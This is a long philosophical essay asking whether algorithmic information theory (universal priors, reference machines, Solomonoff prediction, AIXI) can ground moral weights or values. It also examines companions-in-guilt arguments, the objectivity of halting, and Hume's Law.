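The object x can also be a utility function, so any utility function that a program can compute is the simplest one on some universal machine. For Vera, who had promised to burn her friend's letters, the welfare theory took 500 bits and the fidelity theory 503, which made welfare eight times as probable. On a machine where program 0 outputs the fidelity theory, fidelity takes 1 bit and welfare 501, so fidelity is 2⁵⁰⁰ times as probable. We can put five theories in any order, even with a theory that favors cruelty first, by giving them the programs 0, 10, 110, 1110 and 11110 and running U on whatever follows five 1s.

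### From bits to factors

The choice of machine can still matter even if we rule out such contrived machines, as a defender of the moral proposals might. Sensible machines differ by a constant number of bits, which hardly matters if we only want to know roughly how many bits a large object contains. But the moral proposals turn bits into weights by raising 2 to a power, so a constant difference in bits becomes a constant factor in the weights.

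Suppose that a compiler of a bits lets V run U's programs, and one of b bits lets U run V's. Write w(x) for 2 to the power −K(x). Then for any two objects x and y,

$$2^{-(a+b)}\;\le\;\frac{w_V(x)/w_V(y)}{w_U(x)/w_U(y)}\;\le\;2^{\,a+b}$$

Olek's address was 10 bits longer than Nadia's, so he had 1/1,024 of her weight. If each compiler is only 10 bits long, the invariance theorem allows his weight on the other machine to be anything from a billionth of hers to 1,024 times hers. With compilers of 5,000 bits, as in the example of LISP and Java, the ratio of his weight to hers could change by a factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰.

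Longer addresses would not help, because a ten-bit change alters the weight by a factor of 1,024 even when the address is a million bits long. The comparison with a thermometer also fails, because a new reference machine can lengthen one person's address and shorten another's. Moving the zero of a thermometer changes every reading by the same amount, so the difference between two patients' temperatures stays the same.

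### What evidence can wash out

The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. If a new machine makes the true hypothesis 5,000 bits longer, Solomonoff's upper limit on total prediction errors rises by about 1,700. That increase is large for a short experiment but negligible over an infinite series of predictions.

There is also a convergence theorem. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, derives it from a result that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let P and Q be the universal priors of two machines, rescaled to be proper probabilities, and let Eₙ be the first n observations. Then

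$$\sup_A\,\bigl|P(A\mid E_n)-Q(A\mid E_n)\bigr|\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

with probability 1 according to either prior. The left side is the largest disagreement between the two about any event A. It shrinks to nothing because, by the invariance theorem, neither prior rules out anything that the other allows.

Suppose the hypothesis "1s forever" takes 5 bits on one machine and 15 on another, while "ten 1s, then 0s forever" takes 15 bits on the first machine and 5 on the second. If we ignore all other hypotheses, then after ten 1s, someone using the first machine gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next digit will be a 1, and someone using the second gives the same odds that it will be a 0. The next digit will refute one of the hypotheses, but until then the theorem gives no reason to prefer either prediction. Neth points out that worries about the short run therefore remain.

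The two priors converge only because the hypotheses eventually predict different observations, which "pain is bad" and "pain is good" never do. If one machine makes the first theory a thousand times as probable as the second, and another machine does the opposite, then no amount of observation will bring two people who use these machines closer to agreement. The same is true of people who disagree about how much Olek counts, because no observation could show that an address is too long.

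Moral judgements might serve as data instead. If each judgement is 90 per cent reliable and independent of the others, it provides about 3.2 bits of evidence for one of two theories that disagree about the case. One judgement in ten favours the wrong theory, so the right theory gains about 2.5 bits per judgement on average, and overcoming a bias of 5,000 bits would take about 2,000 judgements. At 55 per cent reliability, it would take about 170,000. We could perhaps collect that many, but people learn their moral views from one another, so the judgements would be far from independent.

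### Convergence or approximation

Neth argues that the convergence theorem is less useful than it looks, even in prediction. Defenders of the universal prior answer the separate complaint that no program can compute it by saying that programs can approximate it, for example by limiting how long they search for short programs. Neth's dilemma is that this reply doesn't work together with the use of the convergence theorem to answer the charge of arbitrariness.

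By Putnam's argument, any computable method of prediction gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations can each rule out a sequence that the other allows, and the convergence theorem then no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed in 2018 that if one prior allows something that another rules out, the first must give some probability to the event that shared evidence drives the two towards complete disagreement.

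This can happen to approximations based on different machines, or to two approximations of a single machine's prior. Requiring all acceptable approximations to share the same blind spots would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

Neth doubts that a physical being can have uncomputable beliefs, and so would doubt the reply that the approximations are only tools for calculating and a person's real beliefs are the uncomputable ones. The dilemma shows only that two sensible approximations aren't guaranteed to agree in practice. But people who hope to approximate a prior over moral theories, or the weights of hospital patients, can't appeal to a theorem about the exact prior to excuse their choice of machine.

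### Agents that never find out

A bad reference machine can do more damage when an agent has to act, because the agent's actions determine what it sees. AIXI, an ideal agent proposed by Hutter, gives every computable environment some prior probability and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can behave terribly when the machine is badly chosen.

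They start with any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. They describe an environment that behaves just as the agent would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. They mix this environment, which they call hell, with the agent's ordinary expectations, and can give hell 100 times as much weight. The mixture is still a universal prior, because it rules nothing out.

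While the agent obeys, the hell hypothesis and its ordinary expectations predict the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. If it disobeys, it gets a reward only if hell doesn't exist, so the expected value of disobeying is at most 1/101 of the maximum reward. The agent therefore obeys for as long as it expects more than that from obeying. Religious and political dogmas can survive in much the same way, because people too frightened to disobey never discover whether the threat was real.

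The dogmatic machine need not be very different from the original. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, it can run the original machine's programs with about 7 extra bits. A compiler that lets the original machine run the dogmatic machine's programs needs little more than descriptions of the original machine, the policy and the number 1/100. If the agent's task is to predict binary digits and the policy gets one digit in three right, the agent does worse than someone tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune, because hell would affect only later rewards.

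Another of Leike and Hutter's machines makes an agent with a fixed lifespan indifferent between all its options. The machine uses the first digits of each program to scramble the agent's actions before the environment responds to them. If the agent has a single choice between left and right, half the weight belongs to programs that swap the two, so both have the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural because its shortest program has more digits than the agent has choices in its lifetime.

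The choice of machine also affects the measure of intelligence proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter. They define an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. They acknowledge that changing the machine can alter which of two agents is more intelligent, though they found little sensitivity among simple agents on natural machines. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum if it is scored using a different machine from its own, and that on some machines doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. A moral theory that ranked policies by a weighted average over possible worlds would have the same weakness.

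### The search for a natural machine

Most people would call U a more natural machine than V, and Müller tried to make this precise. V can imitate U after reading a single 1, but U can imitate V only if given a full description of x, which may take a million bits. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that are hard to imitate.

Suppose we feed a machine random digits and, after each one, note which machine it is now simulating. The sequence of machines is a random walk. If there were only two machines, U and V, and the walk moved from U to V with probability 1/1000 and from V to U with probability 1/2, it would be at U about 99.8 per cent of the time. If the walk over all universal machines settled down in this way, its share of time at each machine would measure how natural that machine was. We could then average algorithmic probability over all machines, weighted by these shares, instead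 of choosing one machine.

Müller proves that a random walk among universal machines doesn't settle down. There is a sequence of universal machines in which the first turns into the second with probability 1/2, the second into the third with probability 3/4, the third into the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at the first machine has at least that chance of never returning. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

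The walk does settle down within some smaller families of machines, but then somebody has to choose the family. Müller also proves that relabeling the outputs of a family that works gives another family that works equally well. For example, one physicist might describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, while another lists the velocities first. Müller concludes that any attempt to get rid of the constants will face this ambiguity, and so must fail. But the theorems cover only one method, and someone could resist the general conclusion by arguing that some descriptions fit the structure of the world better than others, as David Lewis did with his natural properties.

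Relabelling is especially awkward for a prior over moral theories. One relabelling swaps "pain is bad" with "pain is good" and leaves everything else alone. If a family contains the relabelled version of each of its machines, Müller's theorem implies that the averaged prior gives the two theories equal probability. If it doesn't, any difference in their probabilities depends on the choice of family, because the relabelled family is just as good by Müller's standard and swaps their probabilities.

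A more modest remedy is to allow only small machines, as *Universal Intelligence* suggests, or only those with short compilers to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that the second rule just moves the problem to the choice of standard machine. Even so, if every acceptable machine could run every other's programs with at most 100 extra bits, a moral theory that was 300 bits simpler than its rival on one machine would be simpler on all of them. But reversing a theory takes only a minus sign, which adds a few bits, so no theory could be that much simpler than its opposite.

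### Letting physics choose

Perhaps the universe can serve as the reference machine. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, defines the complexity of a message as the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it:

$$C(x)=\min\{\,\mathrm{vol}(M) : M\text{ emits }x\,\}$$

The probability of a message then depends on all the devices that emit it, each weighted by e to the power −λ vol(M), where λ is positive. This handles contrived machines such as V rather well. A device that stores a million random digits needs space for them, which lowers its weight, so nobody can make those digits simple just by defining a machine that has them built in.

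Other choices remain, including the value of λ. Özkural says that 1 would be unbiased, but that a smaller value may be preferable for physical reasons. If one device is 10 units larger than another, it has about 1/22,000 of the other's weight when λ is 1, but more than a third when λ is 0.1. Özkural also proposes six alternatives to volume, based on energy or on energy multiplied by time, and some of them include what it takes to build the device. A small device may use a lot of energy, so these measures could rank messages differently than volume does. Özkural imagines devices that send letters as photons of different frequencies. Müller's relabelling problem arises again here, because somebody has to decide which frequency stands for which letter.

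If physics did settle the choice of reference machine, the most probable moral theory would be the one that the smallest device could print. That would be an objective fact, but it is hard to see what it would have to do with right and wrong, since a device that prints "pain is good" needn't be any bigger than one that prints "pain is bad".

Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, suggests a prior that respects the symmetries of physics. Lightning is no more likely to strike at a longitude of exactly 0 degrees than at 24.35219 degrees, although the first number has a shorter program. Janzing therefore replaces the Turing machine with a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. The grid must be physically universal, which means that by setting up the cells around any finite region in the right way, we can make the region undergo any transformation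 we like. (Janzing left open whether such grids exist, and Luke Schaeffer has since constructed one.)

Half of the grid starts "hot", with every cell set at random, and the other half starts "cold", with every cell set to 0. A pattern's prior probability at time t is the chance that it appears after the rule has run for t steps. Patterns that need a large, carefully prepared environment are improbable, even if a Turing machine could print them with a short program.

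This would remove some of the strangest features of weights based on addresses. Two hospital patients in identical states would have equal weight if their beds were equally far from the boundary between hot and cold, even if only one had a round room number. But a patient deep in the hot half would generally have a different weight from one near the boundary, because the same pattern is harder to create deep in the hot half. The weights would also depend on the rule, the starting state and the time. Janzing mentions that we could average over times by giving time t a weight of 2^(−K(t)), but this brings back Kolmogorov complexity and with it the choice of a Turing machine.

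### What holds on every machine

We could instead accept only results that hold on every machine, rather than look for the right one. *Law without law* (2017) fixes an arbitrary universal machine and relies on the invariance theorem. This is reasonable in a theory about long-run regularities, where constant factors eventually stop mattering.

Some claims from the moral debate hold whichever reference machine we choose. Ω has different digits on different machines, but anyone who knew all its digits for one universal machine could work out which programs halt on any other. So Newsome's ideal agent would be equally well informed on any of them. The choice also doesn't affect the dispute about moral particularism, because if the complexity of the list of verdicts grows without limit on one machine, it does so on all of them.

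Much less of the proposal to weight people by their addresses holds on every machine. The weights always add up to at most 1, so infinite populations still have finite totals. But suppose we compare two worlds with the same inhabitants and call the first better only if its weighted total is higher on every universal machine. If one person is worse off in the first world, we can build a machine that gives this person the program 0 and runs programs for U only when they are preceded by twenty 1s. That person then has a weight of 1/2, and everybody else together has less than a millionth. As long as there is a limit to how well or badly a life can go, adding enough 1s makes this person's loss outweigh any gains to the others, so the first world doesn't count as better.

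So the first world is better on every machine only if nobody is worse off in it and somebody is better off. Economists call this the Pareto principle, and most people already accept it without knowing about Kolmogorov complexity. We can't use it to decide whether to give one person a headache to save a million lives.

Pareto optimality doesn't help us choose between policies either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This standard doesn't mention a reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it when we consider all computable environments, because for any policy, some environment rewards exactly what that policy does and punishes the alternative.

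An agent can meet one demanding standard whichever reference machine it uses. BayesExp, an agent proposed by Tor Lattimore, explores so much that its average shortfall from the best possible performance eventually shrinks to zero. But it has to take risks that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into an inescapable trap where every action is equally useless, because from then on it is doing as well as it can. As a moral standard, this would excuse someone who had ruined everything, as long as nothing could be done about it anymore.

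### Making the machine part of the values

According to Özkural, Solomonoff once found an objective reference machine and dismissed it because it contained no prior information. Solomonoff thought subjectivity was desirable because the choice of machine lets people put what they already know into the prior. Kosoy goes further and denies, in the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, that there is a canonical version of Solomonoff's measure. She says an agent's choice of version is as arbitrary as its choice of utility function.

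This is easy to accept mathematically because we can replace a change of machine with a change of values, just as we could replace Tomas's beliefs about the weather with different values. The agent multiplies each outcome's utility by the outcome's old algorithmic probability divided by its new one.

Suppose an agent uses the toy machine and assigns worlds A and B a utility of 1 each. If it switches to the version that prints B on program 0, it can keep all its preferences by assigning A a utility of 2 and B a utility of 0.4. By the invariance theorem, the factor by which each utility changes stays between two fixed positive limits, so a bounded utility function remains bounded. The agent's choice of machine therefore doesn't matter, provided that it adjusts its utilities to match.

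This seems to me the most coherent response to the problem, but it gives up the idea that the weights could be moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. Suppose a torturer adopts a machine on which his victims have extremely long addresses. On Kosoy's view, he cares very little about those people, but he hasn't miscalculated or overlooked a better machine. Algorithmic information theory gives us no way to show that he is wrong.

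## If simplicity can guide belief, can it guide values?

A defender of the moral proposals could answer that algorithmic information theory cannot refute a stubborn believer either. Suppose a thousand loaves have nourished everyone who ate them, and somebody concludes that the next loaf will be poisonous. The belief contradicts nothing he has seen, and on some reference machine it is the simplest hypothesis. Most of us would still say that he ought to expect a nourishing loaf. People who recommend the universal prior would add that he ought to because that hypothesis is simpler.

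This "ought" is already normative, since it concerns what people should believe, not just what they do believe. So if a formal measure can support an "ought" about belief, it is inconsistent to reject an "ought" about action on the ground that formal measures are never normative. This is probably the best argument by analogy for grounding morality in algorithmic information. It doesn't depend on oracles or distant galaxies, and anyone who thinks we ought to start from the universal prior already accepts its main premise.

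Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument. Fletcher explains in *Uneasy Companions* that such arguments take the features that make people uneasy about one area and find them in a second. If we can't give up the second area, those features are a poor reason for giving up the first. Terence Cuneo develops an argument of this kind in his book *The Normative Web* (2007). He argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about what people have reason to believe. But there are epistemic facts, he concludes, so there are moral facts too.

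The review of Cuneo's *The Normative Web* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists six features that critics dislike in moral facts and Cuneo also finds in epistemic facts. Both kinds of fact depend on ordinary descriptive facts, are supposed to motivate people, and apply to people regardless of what they want. Both also fit awkwardly into a scientific picture of the world, seem to explain little, and provoke persistent disagreement. Cuneo points out that people disagree about whether religious beliefs are credible as deeply as they disagree about morality. He also argues that nobody can sensibly deny all epistemic facts, because if the denial were true, there would be no reason to believe it.

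Even a successful argument of this kind only removes an objection. The review of *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that such arguments offer no constructive defence of morality. A measure can be formal without giving anyone a reason to act, as with the number of letters in a theory's name. A defender of K has to show that K does give such a reason, and the obvious way is to point to its success as a guide to belief.

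### Does the universal prior justify Occam's razor?

Some writers on algorithmic information theory think they can prove that simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs their argument in two steps. First, predictors based on algorithmic probability favour simple continuations of the data. Second, these predictors are reliable, in the sense that their predictions converge to the true probabilities. They conclude that predictors that favour simplicity are reliable.

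The reliability comes from Solomonoff's limit on prediction errors, which also holds when we count losses in bits. Suppose that a predictor loses 1 bit if it gave a probability of 1/2 to what actually happened, 2 bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. Let S be the process that generates the data, and W(S) the weight that the reference machine gives to S. Then

$$R(S,M)\le -\log_2 W(S)$$

where R(S, M) is the total loss we should expect from the universal prior M, over and above the loss of someone who knew S from the start. If S has a weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits over an infinite future.

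The proof assumes that S is computable, or at least that a program can approximate its probabilities from below. Sterkenburg shows that the conclusion comes entirely from this assumption. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved in 2013 that the predictors based on algorithmic probability are exactly the Bayesian predictors that give some weight to every process of this kind, using weights that a program can approximate in the same way. We can therefore describe these predictors without mentioning program length. Under that description, the argument's conclusion is that predictors which assume a computable process are reliable if the process is computable.

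The same limit on losses holds for any Bayesian with a countable list of hypotheses, however they rank them. Suppose one person favors simplicity and gives an unbroken run of 1s a weight of 1/2 and some intricate process a weight of 1/1,024, while another favors complexity and reverses the weights. If the digits are all 1s, the first person loses at most 1 bit and the second at most 10. These limits swap if the intricate process generates the digits. Both people end up predicting well, and the one who favors simplicity does better only if the world is simple.

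Nobody can favour complexity without limit. The weights given to hypotheses add up to at most 1, so nearly all of the very long ones must get almost no weight. But this doesn't restrict how we rank the first billion, which may include every theory anyone will ever think of.

Sterkenburg thought in 2016 that computability might be more plausible as an assumption about us than about nature. If people can only use prediction methods that a program can carry out, perhaps the universal prior does about as well as any method we could use. A theorem supports this. On any data, a weighted mixture of methods loses at most −log₂ w bits more than any method in it, where w is that method's weight. In the 2026 chapter, however, Sterkenburg concludes that this defence fails too, because a mixture of all the methods we could use is not itself a method we could use.

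Relaxing the standard of computability doesn't help. A program can approximate M(x) from below, but the predicted probability that 1 comes after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Both estimates rise as the program runs, so their ratio can go up or down, and nobody can tell when it is close to its final value.

We may still be right to prefer simple hypotheses, but the theory doesn't show why. Nor does it show that the man who fears the next loaf is unreasonable. The companions-in-guilt argument therefore needs a formal norm of belief with better support, and some exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) shows how to derive the rule that we shouldn't believe two propositions that can't both be true. In the derivation, a true belief scores R, a false one −W, and a suspended judgement 0, where W is greater than R. Anyone who believes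 both propositions scores R − W if one of them is true and −2W if neither is. Both totals are below zero, so suspending judgement on both propositions would score higher in either case.

This argument is convincing, but its premises include a value judgement (that truth is worth having and error is worse than truth is good) and a rule of rational choice (that we shouldn't choose an option that is worse than another in every case). It also doesn't involve K. So the argument supports a norm of belief that doesn't use simplicity as a guide, while the formal norm that rests on program length is doubtful.

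### Keeping score

Even if the universal prior should guide belief, the analogy could still fail if beliefs and values differ in a relevant way. One apparent difference is that we can test beliefs against later observations. We can see whether the next loaf of bread poisons anybody, whereas "pain is good" and "pain is bad" predict the same observations.

A realist can reply that observations are less decisive than this suggests. When the next loaf is safe, the man can say that the poison will start with the one after that, and he can keep saying so forever without contradicting anything he has seen. If we think he should have dropped the idea by now, we are relying on a norm about how to learn from experience, and we can't establish that norm from experience without already assuming it.

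*Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a post that defends moral realism, argues that we accept induction, the axioms of mathematics and the reliability of memory because they seem true on reflection, and that some moral claims seem true in the same way. In its example, one dinosaur tears out another's throat. The victim's agony seems to have been bad, even though nobody at the time had moral beliefs.

This reply has some force, because belief and value may both have starting points that nobody can justify from scratch. But people who start from different universal priors can expect their predictions to converge, and no theorem shows the same for values. The appeal to reflection also makes simplicity unnecessary, because if we know by reflection that the dinosaur's pain was bad, we don't need to compare the lengths of two moral theories.

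Another difference is that predictions can be scored. Solomonoff's theorem limits a predictor's losses, but there is no agreed measure of how wrong a set of values is. The realist can reply that there is no single correct score for beliefs either. The Encyclopedia gives the example of two people who agree that a proposition has a probability of 0.65.

| Score for a true belief | Score for a false belief | Expected score of believing | What to do |
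|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 3 = 0.25 | believe it |
| 1 | −2 | 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.05 | suspend judgement |

They have the same evidence and make no mistakes, yet one should believe the proposition and the other shouldn't.

But both of these scores rank truth above error. Rival scores for values would not agree even on which values are correct, since one would give the top score to "pain is bad" and another to "pain is good". We could stipulate that a utility function loses points for departing from the correct one, but no observation would ever reveal how many points it had lost.

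Simplicity is of little use as a guide to values if we can't tell whether it has led us to the wrong ones. The realist may say that this is a problem about knowledge, and that there could be correct values even if we had no way to check them. That is a fair point about moral realism in general, but it doesn't help someone who recommends simplicity as a guide.

### Wanting the truth

According to Solomonoff's theorem, you should use the universal prior if you want to make few errors and a computable process generates the data. Some philosophers think that all epistemic norms depend on our aims in this way. The reviewer of Cuneo's book compares them to facts about fishing. If a race of highly intelligent cows found a book about how to catch fish, they might admire its accuracy but do nothing with it. A race of intelligent seals would treat the same facts as advice. Facts about evidence may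 seem binding only because nearly all of us want to get things right. As Hilary Kornblith has pointed out, almost anyone who wants anything needs true beliefs to get it.

If that is correct, the analogy gives only conditional norms of action. For example, someone who wants the world to contain more logical depth ought to protect libraries. Nobody needs a theory of grounding to accept this, and a torturer who doesn't care about depth can ignore it.

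Cuneo replies with a variant of the stubborn believer. Suppose a man who is determined to think the worst of you sees you rescue some children from a fire, and can't help concluding that you are brave. His belief is justified even though it frustrates his aim, so justification doesn't seem to depend on what he wants. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that the rescue is evidence of courage in the way that smoke is evidence of fire, because it makes courage more probable. That is a fact about the world, and the man could accept it while still wondering why he should care.

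Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, argues that we can't coherently deny that epistemic norms bind us whatever our aims. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although both halves could be true at once. Campbell sees a similar absurdity in this denial. It would be odd to say "The evidence proves that it is raining, but I have no reason to believe it, because I don't care about the truth."

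This is plausible, but part of the oddity may come from the close link between being convinced by evidence and believing. A formal quantity has no such link with action. "This would lower the total depth of the universe, but I have no reason not to do it" may be false, but it isn't absurd. A realist could reply that "This would be wrong, but I have no reason not to do it" is absurd, and many would agree. But that sentence already mentions wrongness, and a theory that grounds wrongness in depth has to explain why lowering depth would be wrong.

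### Are there objective facts about halting?

Mathematics is another possible companion for morality. Christopher Cowie thinks the companions-in-guilt strategy fails, but he considers epistemic facts more promising companions than mathematical ones because epistemic facts, like moral facts, are normative. Goldbach's conjecture, if true, doesn't imply that anyone should do anything. Mathematics might still support moral realism indirectly, by showing that we can know facts we can't see or touch.

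A commenter on *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* argued that Solomonoff induction presumably needs mathematics, and thought it very hard to defend objective mathematical facts in a way that wouldn't also allow moral ones. A critic replied that mathematicians can get by without objective mathematical facts, and gave the example of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel proved that if these axioms are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency. In that case, "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is true in some structures that obey the axioms and false in others. The critic was content to accept both kinds of structure.

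Another participant objected that a program can check every possible proof from the axioms and halt if it finds a contradiction. If there is no fact about whether the axioms are consistent, there is no fact about whether this program halts. That would be a problem for anyone who uses algorithmic information theory, because Ω and the complexity of a string both depend on which programs halt. For example, if program 110 of the toy machine carries out this search, Ω is 1 if the search halts and 0.875 if it doesn't. So if halting isn't objective, the quantities that were supposed to make morality objective aren't objective either.

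The critic held that even the phrase "every possible proof" is ambiguous. Some structures that obey the axioms contain extra "numbers" that come after 0, 1, 2 and all the rest, and one of these can encode a "proof" of a contradiction. In such a structure, the program halts after one of these extra numbers of steps. The critic thought that a real machine's behaviour depends on physics, which is more specific than the axioms, and proposed a science-fiction story in which explorers find a machine that has already been checking proofs for infinitely many steps and build a space station to see if it ever stops. The other participant asked why we couldn't just describe a machine and wonder whether it would halt, without building it. The critic answered that the axioms don't describe a single thing, and are more like a name that several things share.

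Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, discusses the same program and defends the objectivity of halting. The physicist Sean Carroll also suggested that building the machine turns the question into one about physical reality. Clarke-Doane points out that we may never build it, but there still seems to be a fact about what would happen if we did. The objectivity of halting also bears on the consistency of physics. An inconsistent theory implies everything, so it predicts every possible result of every experiment. If consistency depends on which structure we choose, so does whether an experiment confirms a theory. Anyone who thinks experiments really do confirm theories therefore has good reason to accept objective facts about halting.

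Clarke-Doane also agrees with part of the commenter's case. *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane, 2024) argues that our mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident or provable than our moral beliefs, and have no better claim to empirical support. So people who reject moral facts because they don't see how we could know them should reject mathematical facts for the same reason.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion accepted that there could be objective descriptive facts, including mathematical ones, but denied that there are any objective normative facts, whether moral or epistemic. Another agreed that this position was consistent, but said it needed some explanation of what makes normative facts different.

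### Facts that leave the question open

Clarke-Doane starts with geometry. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one parallel to a given line passes through a point outside it, while in hyperbolic geometry many do. As pure mathematics, the two theories don't conflict, because they describe different structures. Clarke-Doane thinks much of mathematics is like this, though not the arithmetic that halting depends on.

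Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, asks us to suppose that morality is like this too, with many properties resembling "ought". Perhaps we ought₁ to kill one person to save five, and ought₂ not to. The question of which geometry is correct disappears once we know that there are several. But even if we knew all the facts about ought₁ and ought₂, we would still have to decide whether to kill the one, because we can't both do it and not do it. Learning that the English word "ought" refers to ought₁ wouldn't help. Clarke-Doane concludes that normative facts, however many or few there are, don't settle what to do.

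Each reference machine can be used to define its own "ought". Suppose someone ought-U to expect whatever the universal prior of machine U makes most probable, and ought-V is defined the same way for machine V. After ten 1s, we may ought-U to expect another 1 and ought-V to expect a 0. Both would be mathematical facts, as objective as facts about halting, but someone who knew both would still have to decide what to expect. Similarly, if the simplest moral theory on U forbids a lie and the simplest on V requires it, both facts can be objective without settling whether to lie.

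Even if one reference machine, or one kind of "ought", is more natural than the others, finding it wouldn't tell us which moral theory to follow. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, responds to the appeal to naturalness with an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities use the word "tasty" for different foods, and all the foods that one community likes happen to contain a certain chemical element. That community's word picks out the more natural property, but its members don't have better taste as a result.

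Sarah McGrath objects that some facts do settle such questions, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Clarke-Doane replies that we can't derive what we *ought* to expect from what will happen. That is correct, but McGrath seems to have found a difference between belief and action. Someone who knows that the next digit will be a 1 already expects a 1, but someone who knows that an act is right may not have decided to do it. This difference doesn't help the case for the universal prior, because people need a prior only when they don't know what will happen.

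*The Normative Pluriverse* criticises how Clarke-Doane presents the challenge, and treats the challenge as a problem for one important form of normative realism. A realist of another kind might say that moral facts make acts right or wrong, and that deciding what to do was always up to us. Clarke-Doane doesn't refute this, and grants for the sake of argument that such facts exist. But the argument does suggest that we could decide what to do without them. To decide whether to pull a drowning child out of a pond, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help. Clarke-Doane doubts that we also need to know that helping would be good, and says that we should help even if, impossibly, it weren't. It would make even less sense to put off helping until we knew the length of a program.

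## What would a valid step from a formal quantity to an "ought" require?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that moral writers reason about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly start using "ought" in every sentence. He wanted them to explain how they got from one to the other. The claim now known as Hume's Law is that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be.

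The moral proposals invite the same complaint, because they lead to arguments like this one:

1. Of all the acts open to Idris, repairing the manuscript would produce the most Q.
2. So Idris ought to repair the manuscript.

Idris is a librarian, and Q is some formal quantity, such as logical depth. Something seems to be missing between the two lines. But Hume's Law is hard to state in a form that is true, and the exceptions include some arguments from mathematics.

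### Tea-drinkers and superb worlds

The logician Arthur Prior published several counterexamples to Hume's Law in 1960. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, presents the best known of them as a dilemma. Suppose the English commonly drink tea. It follows that either they commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot. If this "either–or" sentence is moral, we have derived a moral conclusion from a fact about tea. If it isn't, we can combine it with another non-moral premise, that the English do not commonly drink tea, and derive the moral conclusion that every New Zealander ought to be shot.

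Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, escapes the dilemma by changing the test for a normative sentence. She doesn't look for words like "ought". She imagines a set of possible worlds, some of which are "superb", meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be. If S is the set of superb worlds, then

$$\text{"it ought to be that } p\text{" is true}\iff p\text{ is true at every world in } S$$

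A sentence is normative if we can turn it from true to false just by changing which worlds are superb. For example, "Idris ought to repair the manuscript" is normative, but "Idris is repairing the manuscript" is not.

Russell then proves that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if the truth of the premises guarantees it no matter which worlds are superb. Suppose the premises are true, and some choice of superb worlds makes the conclusion false. If we switch to that choice, the premises stay true because they are descriptive, but the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

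Prior's first argument falls under the "unless" clause because, if the English drink tea, the "either–or" sentence is true whichever worlds are superb. The premises of the second argument, taken together, are normative because, when the English don't drink tea, the "either–or" sentence is true only if New Zealanders are shot in every superb world.

The argument about Idris can't be defended this way. Imagine two worlds, one where he repairs the manuscript and one where he goes home. In both, repairing it would produce the most Q. If only the first world is superb, he ought to repair it, and if only the second is, he ought to go home. The premise is true either way, so it doesn't entail that he ought to repair the manuscript.

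Russell's test also helps when it is unclear whether a word is normative. Newsome's argument about the halting probability began by equating morality with the "optimal" policy. If "optimal" means "best at achieving a given set of goals", changing the superb worlds doesn't affect which policy is optimal, but it does if "optimal" means "the policy we ought to follow". Newsome needs the first meaning to claim that using more digits of Ω is better, and the second to draw a conclusion about morality.

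### Two oughts that mathematics does give us

The exceptions to Hume's Law matter here because mathematical truths are necessary. A claim that is true in every world is true in every superb world, so in Russell's logic "necessarily p" entails "it ought to be that p". Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, used this inference as an objection to an earlier version of the barrier. The third binary digit of the toy machine's Ω is necessarily 1, so it ought to be 1. This derives an "ought" from the halting probability, but one that nobody could comply with or violate.

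A more useful exception comes from George Mavrodes, who pointed out in 1964 that if "ought" implies "can", then "cannot" implies "it is not the case that one ought". No program can print every digit of Ω, so no programmer has a duty to write one that does. This looks like a valid step from a theorem of algorithmic information theory to a conclusion about duty, though it only releases people from obligations.

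Hume's Law is also less damaging to moral realism than people sometimes think. Similar barriers prevent us from deducing claims about the future from claims about the past, or universal laws from particular cases. We can't deduce from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, but we don't conclude that there are no facts about tomorrow. Russell's *Barriers to entailment* (2023) argues that the case for Hume's Law is as strong as the case for these other barriers, and Pigden infers that the law doesn't support the view that moral claims are neither true nor false. He adds that the descriptive facts might still necessitate the moral ones, though the statement that they do would not be a truth of logic.

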